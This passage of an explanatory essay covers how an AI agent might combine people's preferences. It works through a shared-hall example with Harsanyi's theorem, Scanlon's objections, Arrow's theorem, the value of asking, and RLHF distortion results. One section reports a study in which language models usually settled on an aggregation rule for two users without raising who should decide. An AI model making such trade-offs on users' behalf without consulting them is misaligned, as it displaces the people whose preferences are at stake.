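| Market | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.26 |

Concerts now win, although they came last on the original scores and nobody's preferences have changed.

Comparing the original scores requires assuming that a point represents the same amount of dissatisfaction for everyone, so that concerts are 50% worse for Chloe than the study room is for Ana. This is wrong if Chloe simply uses bigger numbers. Rescaling requires assuming instead that everyone's least-liked use is equally bad for them, which is wrong if concerts give Chloe migraines and Ana merely finds study rooms dull. Masthoff adds that rescaling works only if each person likes something. If a viewer rates the chosen clips 2 and all the others 1, rescaling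 would make them appear completely satisfied when they are not.

The agent cannot find out which scale is right by watching what people choose, because both scales predict the same choices. Ana's scores for concerts, the market and the study room are 0, 4 and 6 on the original scale, and 0, 0.67 and 1 on the other. Both scales give the same ranking. On either scale, she is also indifferent between getting the market for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the study room and a one-third chance of concerts, because concerts score 0 and the market scores two-thirds as much as the study room. The agent can therefore learn from her choices that the market is two-thirds of the way from her best use to her worst, but not how large the gap between her best and worst uses is compared with Chloe's.

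The agent could look for other evidence, such as how upset people seem or how much they would pay. It would then need a further assumption, for example that a pound matters equally to Ana and Chloe. (Residents who know that the agent adds up their scores may also exaggerate them.)

Another problem with rescaling is that adding an option that comes last can change which option wins. Suppose someone proposes a car park, which would leave Ana and Ben with a dissatisfaction of 10 each and Chloe and Dev with 5 each. Ana's and Ben's highest score is now 10, so their rescaled dissatisfaction with the study room falls from 1 to 0.6 each. The rescaled totals become 2.00 for concerts, 1.33 for the study room, 1.73 for the market and 3.18 for the car park, so the study room now wins.

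### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of people's utilities, because the assumption that utilities are intuitively measurable and comparable had not survived criticism. Economists had proposed using any formula that fitted one's own value judgements instead. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi started from this situation and derived a sum from premises that do not include addition.

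Mongin (1994) states the theorem compactly. Each person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, as the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern require. The social planner, here the AI, does the same. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function has the form

$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed weights and $b$ is a constant. If the planner also prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive. As with the unweighted sum, minimising dissatisfaction with these weights gives the same result.

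Rules other than minimising total dissatisfaction can select an option that everyone likes less. Suppose two people can either accept a certain dissatisfaction of 6 each or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Each person's expected dissatisfaction from the toss is 5, so both prefer it. But whichever way the coin falls, the sum of squared dissatisfactions is 100 and the worst-off person has 10, compared with 72 and 6 under the certain option. An agent that scores final outcomes by either of these measures would therefore impose the certain option against both people's wishes. An agent that minimises the total would choose the toss, because it totals 10 and the certain option totals 12.

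The agent could instead square each person's expected dissatisfaction, which gives 50 for the toss and 72 for the certain option. It would then choose the toss, but also rank it above both of its possible results, each of which scores 100. An agent that ranks gambles by expected value can't do that, because a gamble's expected value is never higher than the value of its best result. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that it is nevertheless right to prefer the toss to either result, since tossing a coin gives both people a fair chance and simply picking a loser does not. If Diamond is right, the premise to give up is that the planner must rank gambles by expected value.

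A second objection is that the theorem may not add up well-being, because its utility functions represent how people choose between gambles. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Amartya Sen made criticisms of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk. If that ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, they argue, the theorem values outcomes by a weighted version of the original utilitarian sum. This defence is more helpful to someone who already thinks that well-being comes in amounts that can be added up than to someone who doubts it.

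The weights are a bigger problem for the hall. Harsanyi's theorem does not identify them, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. With equal weights, the study room wins. If Ana's points are weighted at 1.7, concerts win. If Ana and Ben have weights of 0.65 each, Chloe 0.1 and Dev 1, the market wins with the lowest weighted total, 8.7, compared with 8.8 for the study room and 8.9 for concerts. The theorem is a strong argument for adding people's points, but it is compatible with every use of the hall.

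*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposed goal for an AI based on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The post argues against adding a term for equality to that goal, on the grounds that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind the term. It also argues that intuitions about distributing good things may not apply to distributing utility. A poor person usually gains more from a hundred pounds than a rich one, so the total rule already favours giving the money to the poor person. The sum of squares, unlike the total rule, gives extra weight to the worse-off person even after the size of each gain has been counted.

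### Separate complaints

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist for their own later benefit, but if Ana suffers so that Chloe can benefit, nothing compensates Ana for her loss. T. M. Scanlon developed a related idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks we must be able to justify a principle to each person separately, so people cannot combine their weaker complaints to outweigh one person's stronger complaint.

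In Scanlon's best-known case, a worker named Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but waiting until it ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him now, however many people are watching. Under the total rule, enough disappointed viewers would outweigh Jones, and the sum of squares only raises the number needed. If Jones's dissatisfaction is 100 and each viewer's would be 1, it takes just over 100 viewers to outweigh him under the total rule and just over 10,000 under the sum of squares.

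Under the worst-off rule, no number of viewers can outweigh Jones. But the rule also ignores numbers when the complaints are nearly equal. An agent following it would leave a million people with a dissatisfaction of 5.9 each rather than leave one person with 6. Few people would accept that, and it seems hard to justify even to the person it spares. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, but that does not help here because 6 and 5.9 are not equal. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has defended a compromise on which complaints add up only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest complaint on the other side. The viewers' complaints would then be too weak to count against Jones, while the million people's complaints would count, but someone would have to decide how strong a complaint must be to count.

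No theorem like Harsanyi's supports the sum of squares. The best argument for it is that it gives extra weight to people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. This is a good reason for choosing some power above 1, but not for choosing 2 in particular, and the hall example shows that the result can depend on the exact power.

### Large shortfalls and low welfare

Rawls would probably not have accepted the worst-off rule as an account of his view. The rule concerns whoever is furthest from what they want, but his principle is about the resources and opportunities of the worst-off group, which may not include that person.

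Suppose A wants 10 and gets 6, while B wants 3 and gets 1. A's dissatisfaction is 4 and B's is 2, although B has less. If the agent can give one more unit to either of them, the worst-off rule favours A, because that reduces the largest dissatisfaction from 4 to 3. A rule that maximises the lowest level of welfare favours B, whose welfare would rise from 1 to 2.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) includes a test case with the same conflict, in which two people rate five options. The first person rates option C 1 and option D 4, while the second rates them 9 and 4. Maximising the lower rating favours D. But the first person's highest rating for any option is 4, and the second's is 9. If each person's ideal is their highest-rated option, C leaves shortfalls of 3 and 0, while D leaves 0 and 5. A worst-off rule that minimises the larger shortfall therefore chooses C, which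 the first person rated 1.

Anyone who finds this unfair is probably thinking of what philosophers call expensive tastes. In a 1981 paper, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately cultivates a taste for costly things. If everyone were entitled to equal welfare, society would have to give Louis more money than people with simpler tastes to keep him as satisfied as they are. Dworkin took this as a reason to equalise resources rather than welfare. G. A. Cohen replied that people deserve compensation for expensive tastes they could not have avoided. An agent that followed Cohen would have to know how each preference arose.

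In the hall example, a demanding taste can change the outcome even if it costs nobody any money. Suppose Dev's ideal becomes a closed hall together with a free house, which he values at 20. All his dissatisfaction scores rise by 10, to 18 for concerts, 11 for the study room and 13 for the market. He is now the most dissatisfied person whichever option is chosen. Both the worst-off rule and the sum of squares switch from the market to the study room, his favourite of the three, even though the house has nothing to do with the hall and he won't get it. His new ideal doesn't affect the choice under the total rule, because it adds 10 to the total for every option.

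The total rule ignores how far away a person's ideal is, but a person whose preferences are intense enough can still decide everything. Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", who always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If we multiply Ana's scores by 10, the totals are 17 for concerts, 52 for the market and 67 for the study room, so she gets her concerts. The other two rules also choose concerts.

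Rescaling everyone's scores to a maximum of 1 would stop Ana, but it would also stop a person in agony from counting for more than a person with a headache. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume fixed upper and lower limits on everyone's satisfaction. These limits prevent anyone from outweighing a large enough society, while still allowing real differences in intensity. In a group of four, one person at the limit may still outweigh the other three.

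Under the worst-off rule, a person can also make everyone else's preferences irrelevant without having any preference about the choice. If a fifth resident has chronic pain that gives her a dissatisfaction of 50 whatever the hall becomes, the largest score is 50 for every use, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the next most dissatisfied person, which leads the agent to choose the market again. But if the study room eased the fifth resident's pain enough to lower her score to 49.9, the agent would choose it for that tenth of a point, regardless of what everyone else preferred.

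### Drawing a line at what people can accept

Measuring everyone from their ideal gives a dreamer like Dev more influence under some rules. One could measure from the point at which an outcome becomes unacceptable instead. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study which options a society should consent to when each person reports both how much they value each option and which options they accept. One of the rules they test chooses the options with the smallest

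$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \tau_i - u_i(x)\bigr),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the lowest value that person $i$ finds acceptable. This is the total rule with acceptability in place of the ideal, so wishes above the line count for nothing.

If each resident accepts any use they value at 5 or more, the scores are 7 for concerts, 2 for the study room and 0 for the market. The market wins because everyone accepts it. If they accept only uses they value at 9 or more, the scores are 15, 10 and 12, and the study room wins. If the line is at 10, which is everyone's ideal, the rule is the same as the total rule. If the line is at 4, the study room and the market both score 0, and the agent needs another way to choose between them.

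This approach gives a fairly natural answer to Scanlon's case. If the viewers can accept a fifteen-minute interruption and Jones cannot accept an hour of electric shocks, only Jones's complaint counts, however many viewers there are. But if the viewers call the interruption unacceptable, their complaints add up again.

Dong and colleagues also propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group of $s$ people out of $n$ can block an option if none of them accepts it and they agree that more than a share $1 - s/n$ of the options are better. With the line at 5, Ana and Ben, who make up half the residents, can block the study room because they both prefer two of the three uses to it, which is more than half. Chloe and Dev can block concerts in the same way, which leaves only the market. A single resident would have to prefer more than three-quarters of the uses to the one they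 wanted to block, which is impossible with three uses. By contrast, a rule that requires only half of the residents to accept an option would allow all three uses.

Dong and colleagues compared several rules on elections from five datasets, including 319 elections in which people ranked four AI-generated responses to ethical prompts. For each rule, they counted the elections in which it selected an option that some group could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power. In the 448 elections from the four non-synthetic datasets, majority acceptance did this 87 times, and minimising the total shortfall below the line never did. In the 600 synthetic elections, majority acceptance did it 115 times and minimising the total shortfall 18 times. Minimising the total shortfall therefore protects minorities quite well in practice, although the formula does not guarantee it. Dong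 and colleagues assume that people report their lines truthfully, although a resident who sets the line at 9 has more influence than one who sets it at 5.

### When the agent knows only rankings

The rules so far require knowing how dissatisfied each person is. Often an agent has only rankings, for instance because people find it easier to say which option they prefer than by how much. Arrow's theorem limits how the agent can combine those rankings.

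*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) explains Arrow's theorem in terms of four properties. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking should do so too (the Pareto principle). The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The group ranking should also cover every pair of options and contain no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. With three or more options, only a dictatorship, a rule that always copies one particular person's ranking, guarantees all four properties.

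Majority voting fails when its results form a cycle, with each option losing to another. Suppose three people vote on how to use a hall. The first ranks concerts first, then the market, then the study room. The second ranks the market first, then the study room, then concerts. The third ranks the study room first, then concerts, then the market. Concerts beat the market, the market beats the study room, and the study room beats concerts, each by two votes to one.

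When scores are comparable between people, the total rule has all four properties and no dictator. It compares two options by adding up their scores, so a third option cannot affect the result and the ranking cannot be circular. Rankings alone do not give the rule the information it needs, and knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if nobody can compare those strengths between people. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can meet strengthened versions of Arrow's conditions even if the planner knows how everyone would choose between gambles.

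Peitler and Schlag think the mistake is requiring independence. They borrow an example from Pearce (2021) about five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer option $x$ to option $y$. Option $x$ looks better judged by rankings alone. But under $x$ those four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a long and terrifying death from an illness. Under $y$ they get 1,000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. Peitler and Schlag imagine four further outcomes, in each of which a different one of the first four children dies. Nobody can choose these outcomes, but each child's preferences about them show that losing one toy is trivial compared with dying. A planner who must satisfy independence cannot use this information.

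Peitler and Schlag derive two rules. Both score each person's worst option as 0 and best option as 1, then choose the option with the largest total score across people. The rules differ in whether the best and worst are taken from only the available options or from everything possible in the setting.

Their proofs assume at least twelve possible options for a group of four, but the hall can still illustrate the difference. If we count only the three available uses, Dev likes the study room best, and concerts and the study room tie with a total rescaled dissatisfaction of 2 each. If we add keeping the hall closed as a possibility, and nobody else likes it less than their least-liked use, Dev's dissatisfaction with the study room rises from 0 to 0.13 and concerts win.

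The toys example seems decisive against judging options by pairwise rankings alone, but it gives weaker support for these particular scales. The scale gives a sensible answer for the children because death is the worst outcome for each of them, so their worst outcomes can plausibly be treated as equally bad. For other groups, the same scale would treat one person's ruin as equal to another's inconvenience. Peitler and Schlag object to an earlier approach because a planner who could freely choose the relevant outcomes could justify almost any decision. Their second rule seems open to a similar objection, since someone has to decide whether a car park or a closed hall is possible in the setting.

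### How people and language models choose for a group

Recommender systems for groups have had to adopt a rule for combining their members' preferences. Masthoff describes three early systems. PolyLens recommended the film with the highest minimum rating, a rule researchers call "least misery", on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. MusicFX, which picked music for a company gym, ruled out stations that anyone hated and favoured those with high average ratings among the rest. Intrigue, a guide for tourist groups, used a weighted sum in which children and disabled people counted for more.

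To see how people handle such choices, Masthoff gave 39 students three viewers' ratings of ten video clips and asked which clips the three should watch together if they had time for one clip, two clips, and so on up to seven. Two viewers gave one of the clips a 10, while the third gave it a 1. Seven students chose exactly the clips with the highest average ratings, which are also those with the highest totals. Five students' choices exactly matched least misery, and another five matched the average after excluding clips with very low ratings. Many of the others also avoided clips that one viewer hated.

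Ten students put one clip ahead of another that every viewer rated at least as high and at least one rated higher. Eight of them chose a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 before one rated 6, 9 and 7, which none of the three rules for the hall would allow. Two of the eight said they looked at how far apart the ratings were. Masthoff concludes that they probably valued fairness above pleasure. They seem to have cared about equality even when it helped nobody.

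In a second experiment, twenty-two academic staff imagined watching the resulting sequences of clips with two friends and judged how satisfied everyone would be. Participants often marked a sequence down because it left out someone's favourite, and Masthoff dropped least misery from the rules worth testing further. The most promising rule multiplied the ratings, which penalises low ratings more than adding them does but less than counting only the lowest one.

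Their answers also suggested that a step near either end of the scale matters more than one in the middle. Squaring dissatisfaction gives more weight to steps near the bottom of the scale, but it gives the least weight to the step from a perfect outcome to a slightly worse one. Only seven or eight people judged each sequence, and nobody watched any clips, so this is weak evidence about real satisfaction.

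Some newer systems choose the rule case by case. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile describe a restaurant recommender that calculates the result of each of six aggregation rules, ranks the rules for the group and uses the top one.

Du tested what general-purpose language models do when nobody names a rule, giving three models 1,200 cases in which two people rated five options and the largest sum and least misery favoured different options. Half the cases used random ratings and half real film ratings. When the request did not say who should decide how to combine the preferences, the models made a single recommendation in 93% to 98% of cases, usually without raising that question. They always made one when the user explicitly left the decision to them. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the largest sum. Nearly all the others matched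 least misery.

| Model | Random ratings, nobody named to decide | Random ratings, model told to decide | Film ratings, nobody named to decide | Film ratings, model told to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

The models could follow a rule when told which one to use, choosing correctly in all 1,500 trials. But when given the same request twice, a model changed its recommendation in 8% to 20% of cases, so Du warns against treating these percentages as a model's settled policy. When users said that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, all three models almost always explained what each approach would recommend and asked which one to use.

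Asking works well for two people choosing a restaurant. It is harder with a whole town, whose residents may disagree about the aggregation rule as much as they do about the hall. Putting the rule to a vote would only raise the question of how to count the votes. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, not a neutral technical step.

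## Acting when preferences are only partly known

The rules for combining people's scores were applied to an agent that knew every score. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure how much Chloe minds concerts. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to her dissatisfaction being 9, as in the original example, and 0.7 to it being 1. It knows all the other scores and follows the total rule.

### Guessing, playing safe and asking

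Chloe's expected dissatisfaction with concerts is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4. Adding Dev's 8 gives an expected total of 11.4, compared with 13 for the study room and 16 for the market, so an agent that minimises expected dissatisfaction picks concerts. An agent that guards against the worst case compares the highest total each use could produce. The highest total is 17 for concerts and 13 for the study room, so this agent picks the study room.

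Guarding against the worst case requires no probabilities, which helps when the agent has no basis for any. But the agent would then avoid concerts even if the chance that Chloe minds them were one in a million. A compromise is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the total the agent gets and the lowest total it could have got had it known Chloe's score. Here that doesn't settle the choice, because the largest regret is 4 points for both concerts, if Chloe minds them, and the study room, if she doesn't.

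The agent could also ask her. If she minds concerts, it chooses the study room, for a total of 13. If she doesn't, it chooses concerts, for a total of 8 + 1 = 9. The expected total is 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 9 = 10.2, which is 1.2 points lower than the best it can do by guessing. So the agent should ask if the trouble of asking adds less than 1.2 points to the residents' total.

If $p$ is the probability that Chloe minds concerts, asking is worth $4p$ points when $p$ is below one half and $4(1-p)$ when it is above. The value peaks at 2 points when $p$ is one half, because concerts and the study room then look equally good to the agent. A question is worth nothing if its answer could not change the choice. For example, the agent gains nothing by finding out whether Chloe's score for the market is 5 or 6, since it would not choose the market either way.

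Oddly, the agent that guards against the worst case has no reason to ask. Chloe might say that she minds concerts, and the total would then be 13, which is what the agent can already guarantee by choosing the study room. If asking cost anything at all, this agent would refuse to do it. The agent that minimises expected dissatisfaction is bolder when it has to guess, but more willing to consult people. (Researchers who study assistance games, models in which an AI has to learn the goals of the person it helps, rely on a similar calculation.)

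This assumes Chloe's answer is correct. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth only $1.2 - 4e$ points, because each answer that rightly moves the agent from concerts to the study room improves the result by 4 points, and each answer that wrongly moves it there worsens it by 4. With an error rate of 10%, the question is worth 0.8 points, and at 30% it is worth nothing.

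People make such errors about their own preferences, and the options an agent offers them can make errors more or less likely. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, give the example of a driver choosing among three routes, only the best of which has any value to her. She confuses the best route with the second best 10% of the time. If an assistant shared her ranking and showed her the top two routes, she would still err 10% of the time. If it wrongly ranked the third route above the second, it would show her the first and the third, and she would always choose correctly.

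The example depends on the assistant's mistake being harmless and different from the driver's. Song and colleagues find that when many kinds of people use the same assistant, the version with the highest total welfare never randomises its list. But in some cases, only an assistant that randomises can leave every kind of user better off than they would be without it.

### Waiting and irreversible choices

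Suppose the choice covers ten years and the scores apply to each year. The agent can't reach Chloe now, but after one year it will know her score, either from her answer or from seeing how she reacts to concerts.

| Plan | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Study room throughout | 130 |
| Concerts throughout | 114 |
| Study room for a year, then decide | 104.8 |
| Concerts for a year, then decide | 103.2 |

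The best plan is to start with concerts and switch if Chloe turns out to mind them. Now suppose concerts require a permanent stage that would rule out every other use of the hall. Switching would then be impossible, and building the stage at once has an expected total of 114. The agent should therefore keep the hall as a study room for a year and then decide, even though the study room is expected to be 1.6 points worse in that year. Waiting up to four years for Chloe's answer would still be better than building the stage immediately.

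Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in a 1974 paper on developing natural land that if one option is irreversible and better information will come later, keeping the other options open has additional value. This holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about expected values. An agent that compared the two uses by their expected totals of 11.4 and 13 would miss this value.

Waiting is only worthwhile if the information arrives. If Chloe never answers, each year of delay loses an expected 1.6 points for no benefit. Some of the losses from delay can also be irreversible, since a resident who dies during the fourth year never hears a concert. A trial may not be fully reversible either, if it changes the preferences it was meant to reveal. After a year of concerts, Chloe may mind them less because she has stopped hoping for quiet.

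### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

To infer people's preferences from their behaviour instead of asking, an agent needs to know how reliably they act on those preferences. Chloe has never been to a concert at the hall, which suggests that she dislikes them, but she might love them and keep forgetting to buy a ticket.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot tell it this. They represent a person's preferences as a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ is a function that turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

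$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Chloe's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible set of preferences.

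Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some of the simplest explanations of Chloe's behaviour are absurd. She might want nothing and just behave that way. She might be perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. Or she might want, at each moment, to avoid doing what she does, and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations add very little to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

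Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. A sensible account of Chloe could be changed so that all her preferences are reversed and she plans as though she were trying to get the worst result by those reversed preferences. The changed account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long. An agent that accepted it would try to give her what she least wants, and nothing she did would count as evidence against the account.

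Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for wine or chocolate. Ideas of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. The argument seems plausible, but nobody has formally defined "sensible". The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The problem of reversed preferences doesn't depend on this argument, because it arises in any language that can express "reverse both" briefly.

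An agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what mistakes they tend to make. Humans must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Asking Chloe does not remove the need for them, because her answer is also behaviour that the agent has to interpret. The error rate of 10% was an assumption of this kind. If the agent assumed instead that she always says the opposite of what she wants, it would find her answer just as informative and make the opposite choice. It seems safe to assume that people usually mean their answers to simple questions, but somebody has to build that assumption into the agent. Armstrong later made finding such assumptions part of a research agenda.

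### What comparisons leave out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for teaching language models what people prefer, people see two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a single scoring system, called a reward model, to everybody's choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A person's choice shows which response they prefer but not how strongly, so for the hall, even error-free comparisons would produce only ties.

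Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare this can cost. Each user $i$ values each response $x$ at some $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and at very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the response they value more. Let $W(x)$ be the average value of response $x$ across a population, and $W(f)$ the average value that a training method $f$ achieves given unlimited comparisons. The distortion of the method is its worst ratio over all possible populations $\mathcal{D}$:

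$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}} \frac{\max_x W(x)}{W(f)}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect. If it is 2, some population gets only half the welfare it could have had.

Suppose a library with 100 users can afford either a ramp or a chandelier. Ten users need the ramp. They value it at 1 and the chandelier at 0. The other 90 value the chandelier at 0.05 and the ramp at 0. The ramp's total value is therefore 10, and the chandelier's is only 4.5. But if everyone votes for the option they prefer, the chandelier wins by 90 votes to 10.

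The chandelier also wins when people choose less reliably. With $\beta = 5$, the ten pick the ramp 99.3% of the time and the 90 pick the chandelier 56.2% of the time, so the chandelier wins 50.7% of all comparisons. A method that used only the overall results would install the chandelier, and the users would get less than half the welfare they could have had. The comparisons do give some information about strength of preference, since the 90 often choose against their mild preference. But the ten care 20 times as much as the others, while their choices are only about eight times as far from an even split.

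Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of loss if each user makes only one comparison. When there are many possible responses, the best distortion that any method can guarantee is

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

or about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. For $\beta = 5$ it is about 2.5, so the library, with a ratio of 2.2, is close to the worst case. Less reliable choices make the bound smaller, because a person who always picks the response they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

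RLHF does worse than this bound. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under ideal conditions, RLHF's reward model ranks responses by how often each would beat another response drawn at random. This is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's rank can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use a reward model. It treats training as a game between two language models, each of which produces a response for people to compare. The goal is a model whose rivals' responses are never preferred to its own more than half the time. If preferences form a cycle, with response A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the model randomises among the three.

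| Method | Distortion if the model can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| NLHF | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |

The last column matters more in practice, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, RLHF can fail badly. Suppose nearly every comparison includes response C, which most people love. Most people also find A slightly better than B, but a tiny minority loves B. B then beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if the model could learn to give C, but the penalty prevents that if the original model almost never produced C. Training instead moves the model from A to B, although A is far better on average.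 When the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can have no upper limit.

NLHF therefore has a much better guarantee, but these are worst cases and are a poor guide to the typical loss. In the library, NLHF would also choose the chandelier. The results also assume that one user's 0.5 counts the same as another's, which is an interpersonal comparison.

The guarantee also does not carry over to dissatisfaction. Suppose everyone's ideal has a value of 1, the best available response has an average value of 0.9, and a method achieves 0.45. Its distortion on that population is 2, but average dissatisfaction rises five and a half times, from 0.1 to 0.55. If the best response were everyone's ideal, dissatisfaction would rise from zero and the ratio would be infinite. An agent that minimises dissatisfaction prefers the same response as one that maximises welfare,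 but a guarantee of reaching a certain share of the possible welfare may be of little use to it.

Asking each person for slightly more information can help a great deal. Suppose one response leaves everyone with a dissatisfaction of 1, and another leaves half the people with 0 and the other half with 2. The total rule ranks them equally, while the worst-off rule and the sum of squares rank the first higher. If each person compares the two responses once, the result is an even split, which a population that didn't care would also produce. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the full range of preferences in the population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also work, and the time a person takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

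### Separate groups, and one user's effect on another

Distortion can be low for the whole population even when the result is poor for some group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to models that are told which groups each user belongs to and can respond differently to each user. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF on each one. If they do overlap, a user who is both elderly and a nurse still gets only one response, and treating every combination as a separate group would leave too little data for each.

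Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a single model for all the groups from one comparison per user. With enough data, it achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every listed group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare using ratings held back from training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF.

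This works because a chatbot can recommend different coffees to different people. It would not help with the hall, which Ana and Chloe have to share. The guarantee also covers only the groups that someone listed in advance.

When people do share a result, satisfying one of them can harm another. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure this harm in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the options. They summarise a model's behaviour by its impact, which is how strongly its choices favour each feature. A person's gain, compared with choosing at random, is their weights multiplied by the impact.

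Suppose a model chooses between a longer and a shorter report for two colleagues to share, and length is the only feature. One colleague gives length a weight of 2 and the other gives it −1. A model trained to choose as the first colleague would picks the longer report 88% of the time, which is 0.38 above an even split. The first colleague gains 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 and the second loses 0.38. Since gains and losses are proportional to this difference, designers can look for the model with the highest total welfare while limiting how much any one person loses. However, the calculation requires knowing each person's weights, and its accuracy depends on the list of features.

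### People who exaggerate

Suppose Ana and Ben exaggerate, each claiming a dissatisfaction of 10 with the study room and 10 with the market. The reported totals are then 17 for concerts, 21 for the study room and 28 for the market, so Ana and Ben get their concerts. Chloe and Dev can respond by claiming 10 for concerts and 0 for the study room. Concerts and the study room then tie at 20, as they do in a majority vote. Once everybody exaggerates, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

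A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, provided that it always names a single winner, at least three options can win, and people may have any preferences. The same is true of rules that collect scores instead of rankings.

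Allowing rules to use chance makes more strategyproof rules possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a set of menus. Each person's menu depends only on what the others report, and the result is always that person's favourite item on it. Exaggerating is pointless because it cannot add anything to the person's own menu. One such rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person by lot and does what they want. For the hall, it would choose concerts half the time and the study room half the time, with an expected total of 15 instead of 13. It would never choose the market, the only use that leaves nobody with a score above 5.

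Another of their strategyproof rules splits the decision into separate questions and puts each to a majority vote. It counts which side each person favours, but not how strongly. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it would also leave the library without its ramp. An agent needs to know the strength of people's preferences to minimise total dissatisfaction, yet strength is also what people can most easily exaggerate.

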